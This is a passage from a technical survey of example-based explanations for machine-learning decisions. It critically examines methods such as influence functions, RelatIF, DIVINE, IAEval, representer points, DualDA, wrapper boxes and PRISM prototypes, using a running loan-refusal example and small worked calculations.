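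$$\text{relative influence}=\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{new}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\|H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\|}$$

In effect, RelatIF ranks examples by the direction in which they move the model and ignores how far they move it. A second version, which limits the change in the model's predictions instead of its parameters, gives similar lists. For "Vasyukov", RelatIF returned "Gasyukov", "Tsayukov" and other names that end in "kov". For the digits, the top-five lists now contained 29,317 different images, with an average probability of 0.92.

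RelatIF's examples still affect the prediction. Barshan and colleagues removed the top example for each of 100 test digits and retrained. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 when influence functions had chosen the example and 0.0084 when RelatIF had, a difference well within the margin of error. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing those chosen by RelatIF.

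RelatIF's division by a positive length keeps the sign of each score, but the result no longer estimates what removing the example would do. In the three-point model from the previous section, which has only one parameter and so only one direction, P, Q and R would all get the same score apart from the sign. RelatIF can also hide information that an applicant would want. If one wrongly recorded borrower has the largest effect on 500 refusals, that is a serious problem for all 500, but RelatIF moves the borrower down every list. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone checking a dataset may want to see both lists. Someone appealing against a refusal might also want to see both.

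### Near-duplicates, and scores that don't add up

Suppose the five top borrowers are five almost identical defaulters. The applicant learns about as much from one as from all five. To avoid this, Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose the whole set $S$ together, by maximizing

$$\sum_{i\in S} I_i+\gamma\Big(\kappa-\sum_{u,v\in S}\phi(u,v)\Big)$$

Here $I_i$ is the influence of example $i$, $\phi(u,v)$ is the similarity between two chosen examples, $\kappa$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ sets how much diversity counts. The algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one that raises the total most. On images of clothing, accepting 10% less influence increased diversity by 50%.

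In law-school data, Bhatt and colleagues looked for the students who contributed most to the gap between the model's accuracy for men and for women. When students were ranked by influence alone, the top eight had all passed with low or middling admission-test scores, and seven were men. A second set of eight, chosen for variety as well as influence, also included five women with good grades who had failed, a different problem in the data that did not show up in the ranking by influence alone.

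DIVINE selects examples that differ from each other, but they can all be outliers. RelatIF selects typical examples, which can all be near-copies of one another. The group score from Tailor and colleagues addresses both problems, since it discounts near-duplicates and doesn't credit examples for label noise.

Adding up individual scores, as DIVINE does, is also risky. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) tested this on a type of model suited to tabular data, such as loan records, by removing top-ranked training examples, retraining the model, and measuring how much the loss on a test case rose. Exact leave-one-out retraining picked the best single example to remove. But removing its top two examples raised the loss less, on average, than removing the top one alone, because the second removal partly cancelled the effect of the first.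 Over larger removals, leave-one-out rankings did only slightly better than random ones. Recalculating the scores after each removal improved every method.

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) proves that picking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail in this way, through cancellation or through amplification, where examples strengthen each other. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) adds masking, where an example looks unimportant until others are removed. So a lender could retrain without each borrower in turn, measure each one's effect correctly, and still choose a bad set of ten.

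### Retraining on the selection

Looking at the chosen examples is a poor way to judge them. Hammoudeh and Lowd call such "eye test" evaluations unscientific, because readers rarely know the dataset well enough to notice that a method has missed better examples, and they tend to see what they expect. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) supports this criticism with a result from image generators. Searching by visual similarity alone, without using the model, returned top examples about as plausible as those from attribution methods.

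A reproduction test asks for more. Gu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *IAEval*, propose one for text classifiers, which they call sufficiency:

1. Rank the training examples by their influence on a test case and take the top 100.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on those 100 alone.
3. Check whether it makes the same decision as the model trained on all the data.

They did this for 100 test cases from each of four datasets, with five random seeds. Feature similarity ranks training examples by how close their internal representations are to the test case's. Gradient similarity compares the directions of the last layer's gradients. Representer points are the signed terms that Yeh and colleagues derived. The table gives the percentage of decisions reproduced.

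| Dataset | Feature similarity | Gradient similarity | Representer points | 100 random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (English film reviews) | 98.6 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 28.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 32.6 |
| ChnSentiCorp (Chinese reviews) | 100 | 100 | 93.0 | 55.8 |
| LCQMC (do two Chinese questions match?) | 97.8 | 98.0 | 65.0 | 47.4 |

IAEval has three other measures. Completeness checks that lower-ranked examples can't reproduce the decision, stability checks that similar test cases get similar examples, and plausibility checks that the examples resemble the test case in meaning and grammar.

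The stability measure can give a high score to a method that selects the same outliers for every test case. On SST-2, pairs of similar test cases shared 66% of their top 1,000 examples under representer points, compared with about 10% under the other two methods. This high overlap is the outlier problem again. On LCQMC, examples with the largest gradients filled 98% of the representer-point lists, whatever the test case. Gu and colleagues checked 100 of these examples by hand and found that 26 were mislabelled, compared with 5 in a random 100.

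### A model that has only seen refusals

A shared label could explain why the supporting examples reproduce the decision in the sufficiency results. If all 100 selected examples have the same label, the retrained model will give that label to everything. A lender who trains a model only on people who defaulted will get a model that predicts default for every applicant, because that is the easiest way to reduce the loss and nothing in the data contradicts it. This model will reproduce any refusal, even if the defaulters don't resemble the applicant and had no effect on the original model.

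Gu and colleagues describe no control for this, and it probably affects their results substantially. A fine-tuned classifier tends to place examples with the same label close together, so the top 100 by feature similarity will usually share a label. Some researchers want this. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) includes an "identical class" test among its minimal requirements and, based on its tests, recommends the cosine similarity of gradients. A method that does well on the identical class test will almost automatically do well on IAEval's sufficiency test.

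Their completeness scores support the same conclusion. To calculate them, Gu and colleagues trained models on groups of ten examples from different points in the ranking, then found the dividing line that best separated groups that reproduced the decision from groups that didn't. Feature similarity scored 91.7 on SST-2, meaning average agreement was 91.7 percentage points higher above the line than below it. Agreement can't exceed 100%, so below the line it averaged at most 8.3%.

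That is suspiciously low. If the lower groups contained only irrelevant examples, the retrained models should have agreed with the full model some of the time by luck, as the models trained on random examples did in 28% of cases. On ChnSentiCorp, agreement was at most 9.4% for models trained on the lower groups and 55.8% for those trained on random examples. Agreement so far below the random level suggests that the lower groups trained the models to predict the opposite label. If so, the completeness score would mostly measure how well a ranking sorts the training data by label.

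The random baseline is also too easy to beat. Gu and colleagues dropped test cases that models trained on 100 random examples got right in at least four of five runs. This was sensible because a pretrained model may need hardly any training data to handle such cases. But it leaves the cases on which random examples do badly, so the random baseline scored 28% on a task with two possible answers.

Another of their experiments avoids the single-label problem. They pooled the top ten examples for each of 500 cases and trained one model on all 5,000, which would normally include every label. Averaged over the four datasets, the model's accuracy on those cases was 87.5% with examples chosen by feature similarity and 41.3% with examples chosen by representer points, compared with 90.2% for the full training data. So the choice of examples can matter a lot. But Gu and colleagues don't test 5,000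 random examples, which might have done nearly as well as those chosen by feature similarity. Nor can results from a pool chosen for 500 cases show that the ten examples for any one case are enough.

A fairer baseline would be a random set of examples with the same mix of labels as the selected set. If the lender selects ten defaulters, it should compare them with ten random defaulters. Both sets will reproduce the refusal, so selecting those particular ten adds nothing. If it selects six defaulters and four good payers, it should compare them with many random draws of six and four. Suppose the selected set yields a refusal in 95% of training runs and the random draws in 60%. Choosing these particular borrowers then adds 35 percentage points. The lender should also check that the retrained model still approves some of the applicants whom the full model approves.

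### Rebuilding the gradient

Retraining a large language model for every explanation is impractical, and free text has no small set of labels to match. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) proposes a score that needs no retraining. It measures how closely a weighted combination of the selected examples' gradients matches the gradient for the test case, which shows how training on that case would change the model. If the match is close, training on the selected examples should change the model in much the same way.

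Write $G$ for the test case's gradient, $A$ for the table whose columns are the selected examples' gradients, and $t$ for the weights. The score is

$$\xi=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|G\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|G-At\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over cases. Schoenegger and Roth report it in decibels, $10\log_{10}\xi$. A score of 0 dB means that the combination is no better than a guess of zero, and each further 10 dB means a squared error ten times smaller. They require the weights to be non-negative, so that irrelevant examples can't cancel each other out, and to sum to one, so that a user can read them as shares of importance.

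They fine-tuned three language models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters (from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families) on a large set of instructions and answers. They then used three methods to rank about 86,600 training examples for 1,000 test cases. DataInf approximates influence functions. LESS compares gradients by their cosine, and *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that this keeps long answers from dominating merely because their gradients are large. BM25 is an ordinary search method that counts shared words and doesn't use the model. The scores below are for ten selected examples.

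| Selection | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful (supporting) | −21.5 dB | −21.8 dB | – |
| Most harmful (opposing) | −22.5 dB | −21.8 dB | – |
| Most influential in either direction | −22.9 dB | −22.3 dB | +22.2 dB |
| Random | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB | −2.6 dB |
| Least influential | −0.1 dB | −0.1 dB | −1.0 dB |

BM25 never gives negative scores, so its highest-ranked examples are those that share the most words with the test case. DIVINE raised DataInf's "most helpful" selection to −18.7 dB, and a method that Schoenegger and Roth developed, which favours examples that represent the top 100 well, raised it to at most −18.2 dB.

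At face value, these results count strongly against using supporting examples as explanations. Ten random documents explain the output better than the ten most helpful ones, and DataInf's best selection is the ten documents that mattered least. Schoenegger and Roth defend that selection by arguing that removing those documents is least likely to change the prediction, which fits their prediction-constrained view of influence, but it is still a strange explanation to give anyone.

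### Is the score measuring relevance or size?

Suppose, for example, that the test gradient is (1, 0) and we select one training example at a time. The weights must sum to one, so that example's weight must be 1.

| Example | Gradient | Score with weight 1 | Score with the best non-negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, right direction but long | (12, 0) | −20.8 dB | perfect |
| V, opposite direction and long | (−12, 0) | −22.3 dB | 0 dB |
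| W, irrelevant and tiny | (0, 0.1) | −0.04 dB | 0 dB |

U points in exactly the right direction but scores very badly. W scores best even though it is unrelated to the test case, because it is too small to add much to the error. This pattern is very close to the reported one, with supporting examples near −21 dB, opposing examples slightly lower, and the least influential examples just under zero.

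The reported scores are evidence that size matters. A score of −21.5 dB means that the squared error is about 140 times the squared length of the test gradient, so the error is about 12 times as long as the test gradient. The weighted combination must therefore be at least about 11 times as long as the test gradient. This is slightly odd, since Schoenegger and Roth scaled gradients to the same length when ranking the examples. They can't have done so when scoring them, because then no score could fall below about −6 dB.

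The paper's method of finding the weights makes the score worse. It first finds the best weights with no restrictions, then moves to the nearest weights that satisfy both rules. For U and W together, this gives weights of 0.54 and 0.46 and a score of −14.8 dB. Weights of 1/12 and 11/12 also satisfy both rules but give +20.8 dB.

An appendix discusses other restrictions, including a version without the rule that the weights sum to one. Schoenegger and Roth report no substantial differences in the final rankings "in preliminary experiments", but the appendix gives only statistics about the weights, not scores or rankings. The order of the methods may well be the same without the rule, but the scores could not be negative, because a best fit that is free to set every weight to zero never does worse than 0 dB. The finding that supporting examples are worse than no examples therefore comes from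 the restriction, and whether they are worse than random ones remains open.

The score can still be useful. An example with a huge gradient may well be one of the outliers that RelatIF is designed to avoid, and penalizing it may be right. But the score doesn't distinguish relevant examples with large gradients from irrelevant ones.

### Does a high score predict what training does?

Schoenegger and Roth also checked the score against actual training. They trained each finished model for one more step on the selected examples and measured how much more probable its original output became, compared with one step on a random set of the same size. The measurement seems sound, because 98.5% of the time, training on the test case itself raised the probability of its output more than training on a random example did.

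The correlation between the score and this gain was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 dB. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that high scores predict support for the output, while low scores are of little use for predicting it.

Their appendix splits the second figure by method, and the result is much less reassuring. Above 0 dB, the correlation across the three models was between 0.48 and 0.53 for BM25, between −0.42 and −0.06 for DataInf, and between −0.38 and −0.06 for LESS. So for the two influence methods, selections with higher scores gave the output less support. The combined figure of 0.58 must come from BM25's selections and from the gap between BM25 and the other methods. The check supports using the score for word-overlap search such as BM25, but the score was meant to assess a different kind of method.

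Word overlap doesn't always do this well. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used a similar one-step test, the tail-patch score, on facts that a language model had learned from 365 million passages. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a version of the test that trains the finished model for one step on all the top examples as a single batch, then measures the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. In the 2024 paper, a gradient-based method called TrackStar scored over 2.5 times as high as BM25, a word-overlap method. BM25 often found passages that stated the fact, but these were often not the ones that most affected the prediction. Scaling all gradients to the same length was critical for TrackStar, which otherwise tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages.

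The two results may differ because of the data. Instruction datasets can contain many near-copies of the same request, which a word search would find easily. A near-copy of the test case would have almost the same gradient. This would also explain how BM25 reached +22 dB, which means the error was only about 8% as long as the gradient.

One-step tests start from a model already trained on all its data, so they can show that the selected examples push towards the decision, but not that those examples would be enough to produce it. One more training step on any ten defaulters will also make almost any applicant's refusal more probable, so a lender that tried this test should compare the selected defaulters with ten random defaulters, not ten random borrowers.

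## Can a model be built so that its decisions come from the examples it shows?

The methods so far estimate which training examples influenced a finished model. A lender could instead choose a model that computes each decision from particular past cases, so that listing those cases describes the calculation itself. Such a model passes a reproduction test automatically, but it may be less accurate and may use far more cases than anyone can read.

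### Nearest-neighbour voting

The simplest model of this kind finds the $k$ training examples closest to the new case and takes a majority vote. Suppose a lender uses five neighbours, and these are the seven past borrowers closest to an applicant:

| Borrower | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Outcome | repaid | defaulted | repaid | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | defaulted |

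Three of the first five borrowers defaulted, so the lender refuses the loan. The three who defaulted support the refusal, and the two who repaid oppose it. In this model a borrower's label determines whether the borrower supports or opposes the decision, so the lender doesn't need to compute a Hessian to find out. If the lender deleted all the borrowers on file except these five, the vote would stay the same.

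But if the lender deletes borrower 2, borrower 6 joins the vote and the good payers win by three to two. Each of the three defaulters is therefore a flip set by itself, but only because the next-nearest borrower happened to repay. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* that such a vote depends on two distances. With five neighbours, the lender refuses if the third-nearest defaulter is closer than the third-nearest good payer. Here the distances are 0.6 and 0.7, so the decision was close.

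Reproducing the refusal from the five neighbours alone proves little, because a file of any three defaulters and two good payers would produce a refusal for every applicant. The five neighbours are a good explanation because the lender's rule picked them for this applicant from 20,000 borrowers, which a reproduction test doesn't measure.

### Support minus opposition

A support vector machine replaces equal votes with weighted similarities. In the version that Bley and colleagues describe, the score for a new case $x$ is

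$$s(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_i\|^2}+\theta$$

Here $u_i$ is a past borrower, $y_i$ is +1 for a defaulter and −1 for a good payer, and $\alpha_i$ is a nonnegative weight set in training, which is zero for many borrowers. The exponential measures similarity, which falls with distance at a rate set by $\gamma$. The lender refuses if the score is positive. The defaulters' terms make up the support for refusal and the good payers' terms make up the opposition, so the score is support minus opposition plus the constant $\theta$. This constant is not tied to any borrower, but it can decide the outcome in a close case.

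The last layer of a neural network can take a similar form. Let $f_i$ be the representation of training example $i$, meaning the list of numbers that the network passes to its last layer. Suppose training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty $\rho\|W\|^2$ on the last layer's weights. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so for each class $c$

$$2\rho\,w_c+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ic}}\,f_i=0$$

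where $s_{ic}$ is the score of example $i$ for class $c$. Solving for $w_c$ gives a weighted sum of the training representations, and multiplying by the new case's representation gives its score:

$$s_c(x_{\text{new}})=\sum_i\alpha_{ic}\,f_i^\top f_{\text{new}},\qquad \alpha_{ic}=-\frac{1}{2\rho n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s_{ic}}$$

This is the representer form that Yeh and colleagues derived. With the logarithmic loss, $\alpha_{ic}$ is proportional to $1-p_{ic}$ if the example has label $c$ and to $-p_{ic}$ if it doesn't, where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for that example. Examples that the model classifies confidently and correctly therefore get almost no weight, while mislabelled ones get a lot, which makes representer points prone to the outlier problem.

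The similarity in this formula is a dot product, which can be negative. A good payer has a negative weight for refusal, but multiplying that weight by a negative similarity gives a positive result. So good payers can support a refusal by contrast, as in the groups that Nematov and colleagues distinguish.

### The original model or a stand-in?

The sum is exact for the original network only if its developers trained the last layer with that penalty until the gradient reached zero, which few do. The usual remedy, as Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) describe in *DualXDA*, is to keep the earlier layers and retrain the last one with the penalty added. The sum then applies to the retrained layer, whose scores may differ from those of the original.

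Yolcu and colleagues' own method, DualDA, uses a support vector machine as the stand-in. It keeps the same weighted sum but changes the loss. An example's loss is zero when the score for its recorded class is at least 1 higher than the score for any other class, and examples beyond that margin drop out of the sum. For a network that classifies photographs of animals, the sparsest setting accounted for the whole score with only 0.1% of the training images. DualDA took at most 4 milliseconds per image, while the original way of calculating influence functions took 35 minutes for one animal photograph.

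Yolcu and colleagues compared the stand-in with the original network on three image datasets and found that its last-layer weights, scores and decisions were all highly similar. Retrained representer layers did about as well. But when they kept only the largest weights in the representer sum, as many as DualDA uses, the match was poor on two of the datasets, even when they removed the fewest weights. The largest terms can therefore reproduce very little, even if the sum over all the training examples is exact.

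A stand-in model can also reach a different decision from the original about a particular person, even when the two are very similar on average. Before using a stand-in to explain a refusal, a lender should at least check that it gives the same decision for that applicant.

### The terms in the sum are not the effects of removal

Deleting an example can change the score by more or less than that example's term, because retraining can also change the other examples' weights. For example, suppose a support vector machine with one feature, no constant term, and a penalty of 0.9 per unit of loss is trained on a defaulter at +1 and a good payer at −0.5. Training gives the feature a weight of 1, so an applicant at +1 gets a score of 1 for refusal.

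| Past case | Term in the score | Score after retraining without the case | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter at +1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Good payer at −0.5 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The good payer supplies almost half the score, but removing that borrower lowers it by only a tenth, because the defaulter's weight rises and makes up most of the difference. Both terms have the right sign and correctly describe the finished model, but they don't show what would have happened without the good payer.

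Yolcu and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to connect the two. Under the theorem, if an example does not lie exactly on the margin, reducing its weight in training very slightly changes the score at a rate equal to its DualDA term. In the small model above, the good payer is not on the margin and has a term of 0.45, but slightly reducing that borrower's weight leaves the score at exactly 1 because the defaulter, who is on the margin, offsets the change. The theorem therefore appears to also require that no other example lie on the margin, and trained support vector machines usually have some that do.

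### Wrapper boxes

If a stand-in is nearly as accurate as the network, the lender could let the stand-in make the decisions. Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, do this for text. They train a language model for the task in the usual way, take the representations from just before its last layer, and fit a simpler model to them. They use three kinds:

- Nearest neighbours, which vote as in the loan example.
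- A decision tree, which sorts training examples into groups, called leaves, by a series of yes-or-no splits. The examples in the new case's leaf vote.
- Clustering, which divides the training data into as many clusters as there are classes. The new case gets the majority label of the cluster whose centre is closest.

Su and colleagues tested these on two datasets. ToxiGen contains 9,900 machine-written statements that people rated as toxic or benign. e-SNLI contains about 569,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to judge how the second sentence relates to the first. The table shows each language model's accuracy and the change, in percentage points, when a wrapper decides instead.

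| Dataset | Language model | Its accuracy | Nearest neighbours | Tree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | BART | 80.85% | +0.74 | +0.32 | −0.96 |
| ToxiGen | DeBERTa | 82.77% | +0.96 | −0.22 | −0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Flan-T5 | 81.38% | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| e-SNLI | BART | 90.28% | +0.11 | −0.92 | −2.82 |
| e-SNLI | DeBERTa | 91.75% | −0.77 | +0.18 | −0.84 |
| e-SNLI | Flan-T5 | 90.85% | −0.62 | +0.01 | −0.12 |

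These changes in accuracy are small, and some are gains. That isn't very surprising, since the language model has already arranged the examples so that a simple last layer can separate them. But three quarters of the ToxiGen statements are benign, so a model can miss many of the toxic ones and still have high accuracy. DeBERTa caught 74% of the toxic statements on its own, but only about 62% with a tree on top. Su and colleagues found few statistically significant differences on ToxiGen, but its test set has only about a thousand statements, so fairly large differences could go undetected.

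The wrapper's examples accurately explain its own decisions, but they explain the language model's decisions only to the extent that the two agree. Su and colleagues do not try to imitate the language model's decisions. If a platform uses the nearest-neighbour vote to decide which posts to remove, it can truthfully show a user the posts that determined the decision. If the language model decides and the platform shows the neighbours afterwards, they are a post hoc explanation.

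Even when the wrapper makes the decision, the language model determines which examples count as neighbours, using a representation learned from the whole training set. A nearest-neighbour vote reproduces the decision from five examples only if that representation stays fixed. An example is easy to delete from the vote, but removing its influence on the representation requires retraining the language model. Su and colleagues' search for flip sets, for instance, refits only the wrapper.

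### How many examples can the lender show?

A faithful explanation shows every example the model used to make its decision, which may be too many to read. Su and colleagues set out three choices: the lender can show all the examples, show a selection, or build a model that uses fewer. Showing a selection makes the explanation less faithful, and using fewer examples may make the model less accurate.

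In the loan example, if the lender shows only the three nearest of the five borrowers, the applicant sees two good payers and one defaulter, which looks like a case for approval. Su and colleagues suggest choosing nearest examples whose majority agrees with the decision. The lender would then replace a closer good payer with a more distant defaulter, making the refusal look better supported than it was in the vote. If the lender instead consults only three neighbours, the explanation is complete and short, and average accuracy might hardly change, but this applicant gets the loan instead of a refusal.

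Clustering is an extreme case. Su and colleagues say that it reduces the training set to two or three examples, but these are cluster centres, which are averages and don't match any actual text. A complete explanation would have to list the cluster's members, which for ToxiGen could mean thousands of statements, and everyone whose case fell in the same cluster would get the same list. A short list of typical members would be readable, but it would contain nothing specific to the particular case.

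### Rebuilding a new case from past cases

Voting ignores whether the neighbours are close to the new case or only closer than the other past cases. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduced SimplEx, a method for explaining an existing model's output that measures this. SimplEx approximates the new case's representation with a weighted average of past cases' representations, using non-negative weights that add up to one. The distance between this average and the new case's actual representation is called the corpus residual.

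The Accountable Offline Controller, from Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same idea to choose actions, such as treatments, from a file of past decisions and their outcomes. It works as follows:

1. Train a network to predict the outcome from the situation, its history and the action. The last layer must be linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation.
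2. For a new situation, draw a set of candidate actions at random and calculate the representation of each.
3. For each candidate, find a small group of past cases whose representations surround it, and the mix of them that comes closest to it.
4. Estimate the candidate's outcome by applying the same weights to the past cases' outcomes.
5. Reject candidates whose corpus residual is too large, and take the best of the rest.

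Suppose the representation has only two numbers, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the network predicts an outcome of $0.3b_1+0.4b_2$, where higher is better. The file holds patient A at (0, 0) with outcome 0, patient B at (4, 0) with outcome 1.2, and patient C at (0, 4) with outcome 1.6. A doctor considers three treatments for a new patient.

| Treatment | Position | Closest mix | Corpus residual | Estimate from the mix | Network's own estimate |
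|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | ½ A, ¼ B, ¼ C | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | ¼ A, ¼ B, ½ C | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (3, 3) | ½ B, ½ C | 1.41 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Treatments 1 and 2 lie inside the triangle that the three patients form, so a mix of the patients can match each exactly. Treatment 3 lies outside, and the nearest point in the triangle is (2, 2), halfway between B and C. Treatment 3 has the best estimate in both columns, but the controller allows a maximum residual of 1, so it rejects treatment 3 and recommends treatment 2.

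The residual limits how far the two estimates can differ, because a linear prediction changes by at most its steepness times the distance moved. Here the steepness is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ and the residual for treatment 3 has length 1.41, so the estimates can differ by at most 0.5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.71. The actual difference is 0.7.

This guarantee is about how closely the mix matches the network's estimate, not what happens to the patient. If the network is wrong about patients near (1, 2), the mix can be wrong too, even when the residual is zero. The derivation also assumes that each past patient's recorded outcome equals the network's prediction for that patient, which is true in the small example but rarely in a hospital.

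The number of examples needed depends on the size of the representation. In two dimensions, three examples are enough, and in general the mix may need one more example than there are dimensions. A representation of 1,000 numbers could require 1,001 patients.

### Refusing poorly supported actions

Sun and colleagues show that the rejection step is essential. In a simulated pendulum-balancing task, where scores closer to zero are better, the controller scored −1.25 when it kept the half of the candidate actions with the smallest residuals, −503 when it kept 90%, and −853 when it kept them all. With the weaker limits, the controller chose actions that looked good only because the data contained no information about them.

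In the same task, a nearest-neighbour controller scored −670, while the best black-box method scored −1.34. A model that decides from examples can match a black box on this task, but its performance depends heavily on how it combines the examples.

Distances in a learned representation have no natural scale, so Sun and colleagues keep a fixed share of the candidates instead of setting a maximum distance. The controller therefore always accepts some action, even if every candidate is far from anything in the file. A hospital would probably also want a fixed maximum distance, so that the system can decline to recommend any treatment.

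For their healthcare experiment, Sun and colleagues used records of more than 6,000 patients on a general medicine ward in California, with 8 fixed characteristics and 35 measurements over time. The task was to predict whether clinicians would give a patient oxygen therapy. A version of the controller that learns only from clinicians' choices, not from outcomes, agreed with the clinicians about as often as a neural network did. In hard cases near the boundary between the two choices, its mix included some patients who had received oxygen and some who had not, which helps a reader see that the decision was close.

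The experiment measured agreement with clinicians, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better. It also didn't test a choice among many treatments, since clinicians either gave oxygen or didn't.

### Prototypes in a language model

A language model makes a decision for every word or part of a word it writes, and its training data contain billions of these units, so using individual examples for each decision is hard. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, which uses a few thousand learned prototypes instead. At each position, PRISM picks the prototypes most similar to the current representation and adds up their contributions to the score of every possible next word. The contributions can be positive or negative, so a prototype may support one word and oppose another.

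A model trained on children's stories received a prompt ending "it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for common phrases supported "bit" as the next word, one for practical actions supported "help", and a third supported "love" and "care". For each prototype, PRISM can also retrieve training passages with similar representations.

Ley and colleagues compared PRISM with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They averaged each model's scores over seven tests of reading and common sense.

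| Training data | Parameters | Ordinary model | PRISM | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 44.23% | 42.91% | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 46.20% | 44.88% | −1.32 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 47.35% | 45.22% | −2.13 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 48.89% | 48.95% | +0.06 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 49.67% | 47.32% | −2.35 |

Random guessing would average about 36% on these tests, so a loss of 2.35 points is about a sixth of what the ordinary model had gained over guessing. PRISM needed 50 billion tokens of the Nemotron data to match the result the ordinary model reached after 10 billion. It also predicted unseen text less well than the ordinary model in all five comparisons, including the one where the two tied on the tests. The tie came from a later run with more prototypes and fewer active at a time, which may have helped. These models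 are small by current standards, and nobody knows yet whether the gap would close or widen in models as large as the leading ones.

PRISM's sum is exact because it includes a residual term for whatever the prototypes don't capture. In the model trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the average loss from 1.25 to about 1.89, while removing the prototypes raised it to about 9.3. The model's predictions therefore depend mostly on the prototypes, but a list of prototypes doesn't fully explain them.

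The prototypes are also averages rather than training examples. Some earlier image classifiers replaced each prototype with its nearest training example, but Ley and colleagues chose not to, because a passage has one next word while a prototype represents a range of possible next words. The passages that PRISM retrieves therefore illustrate what a prototype stands for but take no part in the calculation, and removing one from training might change nothing.

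The prototypes affect the output. When Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 prototypes (of 16,384) that they had linked to sexual content, the average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the quality of the text barely changed. The corresponding test for training examples would be to retrain the model without them, which they leave to future work.

### What makes two cases similar?

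All these models depend on a measure of similarity, and most of them learn it. An applicant may accept that five past borrowers decided her case and still ask why the lender compared her with those five. If the answer is that a network placed them near her in a space of a thousand unnamed dimensions, the lender has explained the decision with a similarity measure that is itself unexplained. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier prototype models were fragile when similarity inside the model didn't correspond to any meaningful similarity between the cases.

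For models that measure distance on the original features, Bley and colleagues can show how much each feature contributed to a decision. They rewrite nearest-neighbour voting and support vector machines as small networks that make exactly the same decisions, built from comparisons between one example of each class. Suppose an applicant has an income of 3 (in tens of thousands) and 5 late payments. A defaulter had an income of 2 and 5 late payments, and a good payer had 6 and 1. The applicant's squared distance is 1 to the defaulter and 25 to the good payer, so the comparison favours refusal by 24. Income contributes 8 of this and late payments 16. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that both features made her case more like the defaulter's, and that late payments counted for more.

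The answer still depends on the lender's choice of units. If the lender measured income in thousands, the same comparison would give 800 for income and 16 for late payments. But the lender can be asked to defend that choice, which is harder with a learned representation.

For deep networks, Yolcu and colleagues trace each training example's term back through the network to the pixels of both images. For one photograph of a wolf, pictures of wolves among grass or leaves gave strong support, and the strongest opposing examples were all foxes. The resulting maps showed that much of the foxes' opposition came from the eyes and snout, which a reader could only have guessed from the examples alone.

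Yolcu and colleagues also checked the maps by editing a handwritten 2. Three of its five top supporting examples had a similar arc at the top. When they erased the arc, support from those three fell by about 67% and support from the other two by about 51%. When they erased the base instead, support from the three fell by about 60% and support from the other two by about 70%. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are modest and come from one digit.

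This reply brings back some of the difficulty these models were meant to avoid. The weighted sum is exact for the stand-in, but the map of pixels depends on rules for passing credit back through the layers, and Yolcu and colleagues used different rules for different layers to make some maps easier to read. A lender with a few dozen named features may have little reason to accept this difficulty, since distance-based models often work well on such data and their similarities can be split feature by feature. Photographs and free text are hard to handle without a learned representation, so the lender or hospital can show exactly which examples counted but can only estimate why the model treated them as similar.

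## Can training examples be used like legal precedents for and against a decision?

Lawyers often argue from past cases. One side cites an earlier decision, and the other replies that the facts were different or cites a decision that went the other way. A lender could defend a refusal the same way, by citing past applicants. Researchers in AI and law have been writing exact rules for this kind of argument since the 1980s, and some now apply those rules to training data. Unlike nearest-neighbour voting, the rules need no measure of distance, but someone has to specify which facts favour each side.

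### When a precedent forces a decision

A case consists of an outcome and a set of factors, which are facts that count for one side or the other. Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, take their central rule from John Horty's theory of precedent. A past case forces the same outcome in a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor that favoured that outcome in the past case.
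- The new case has no factor against that outcome that the past case lacked.

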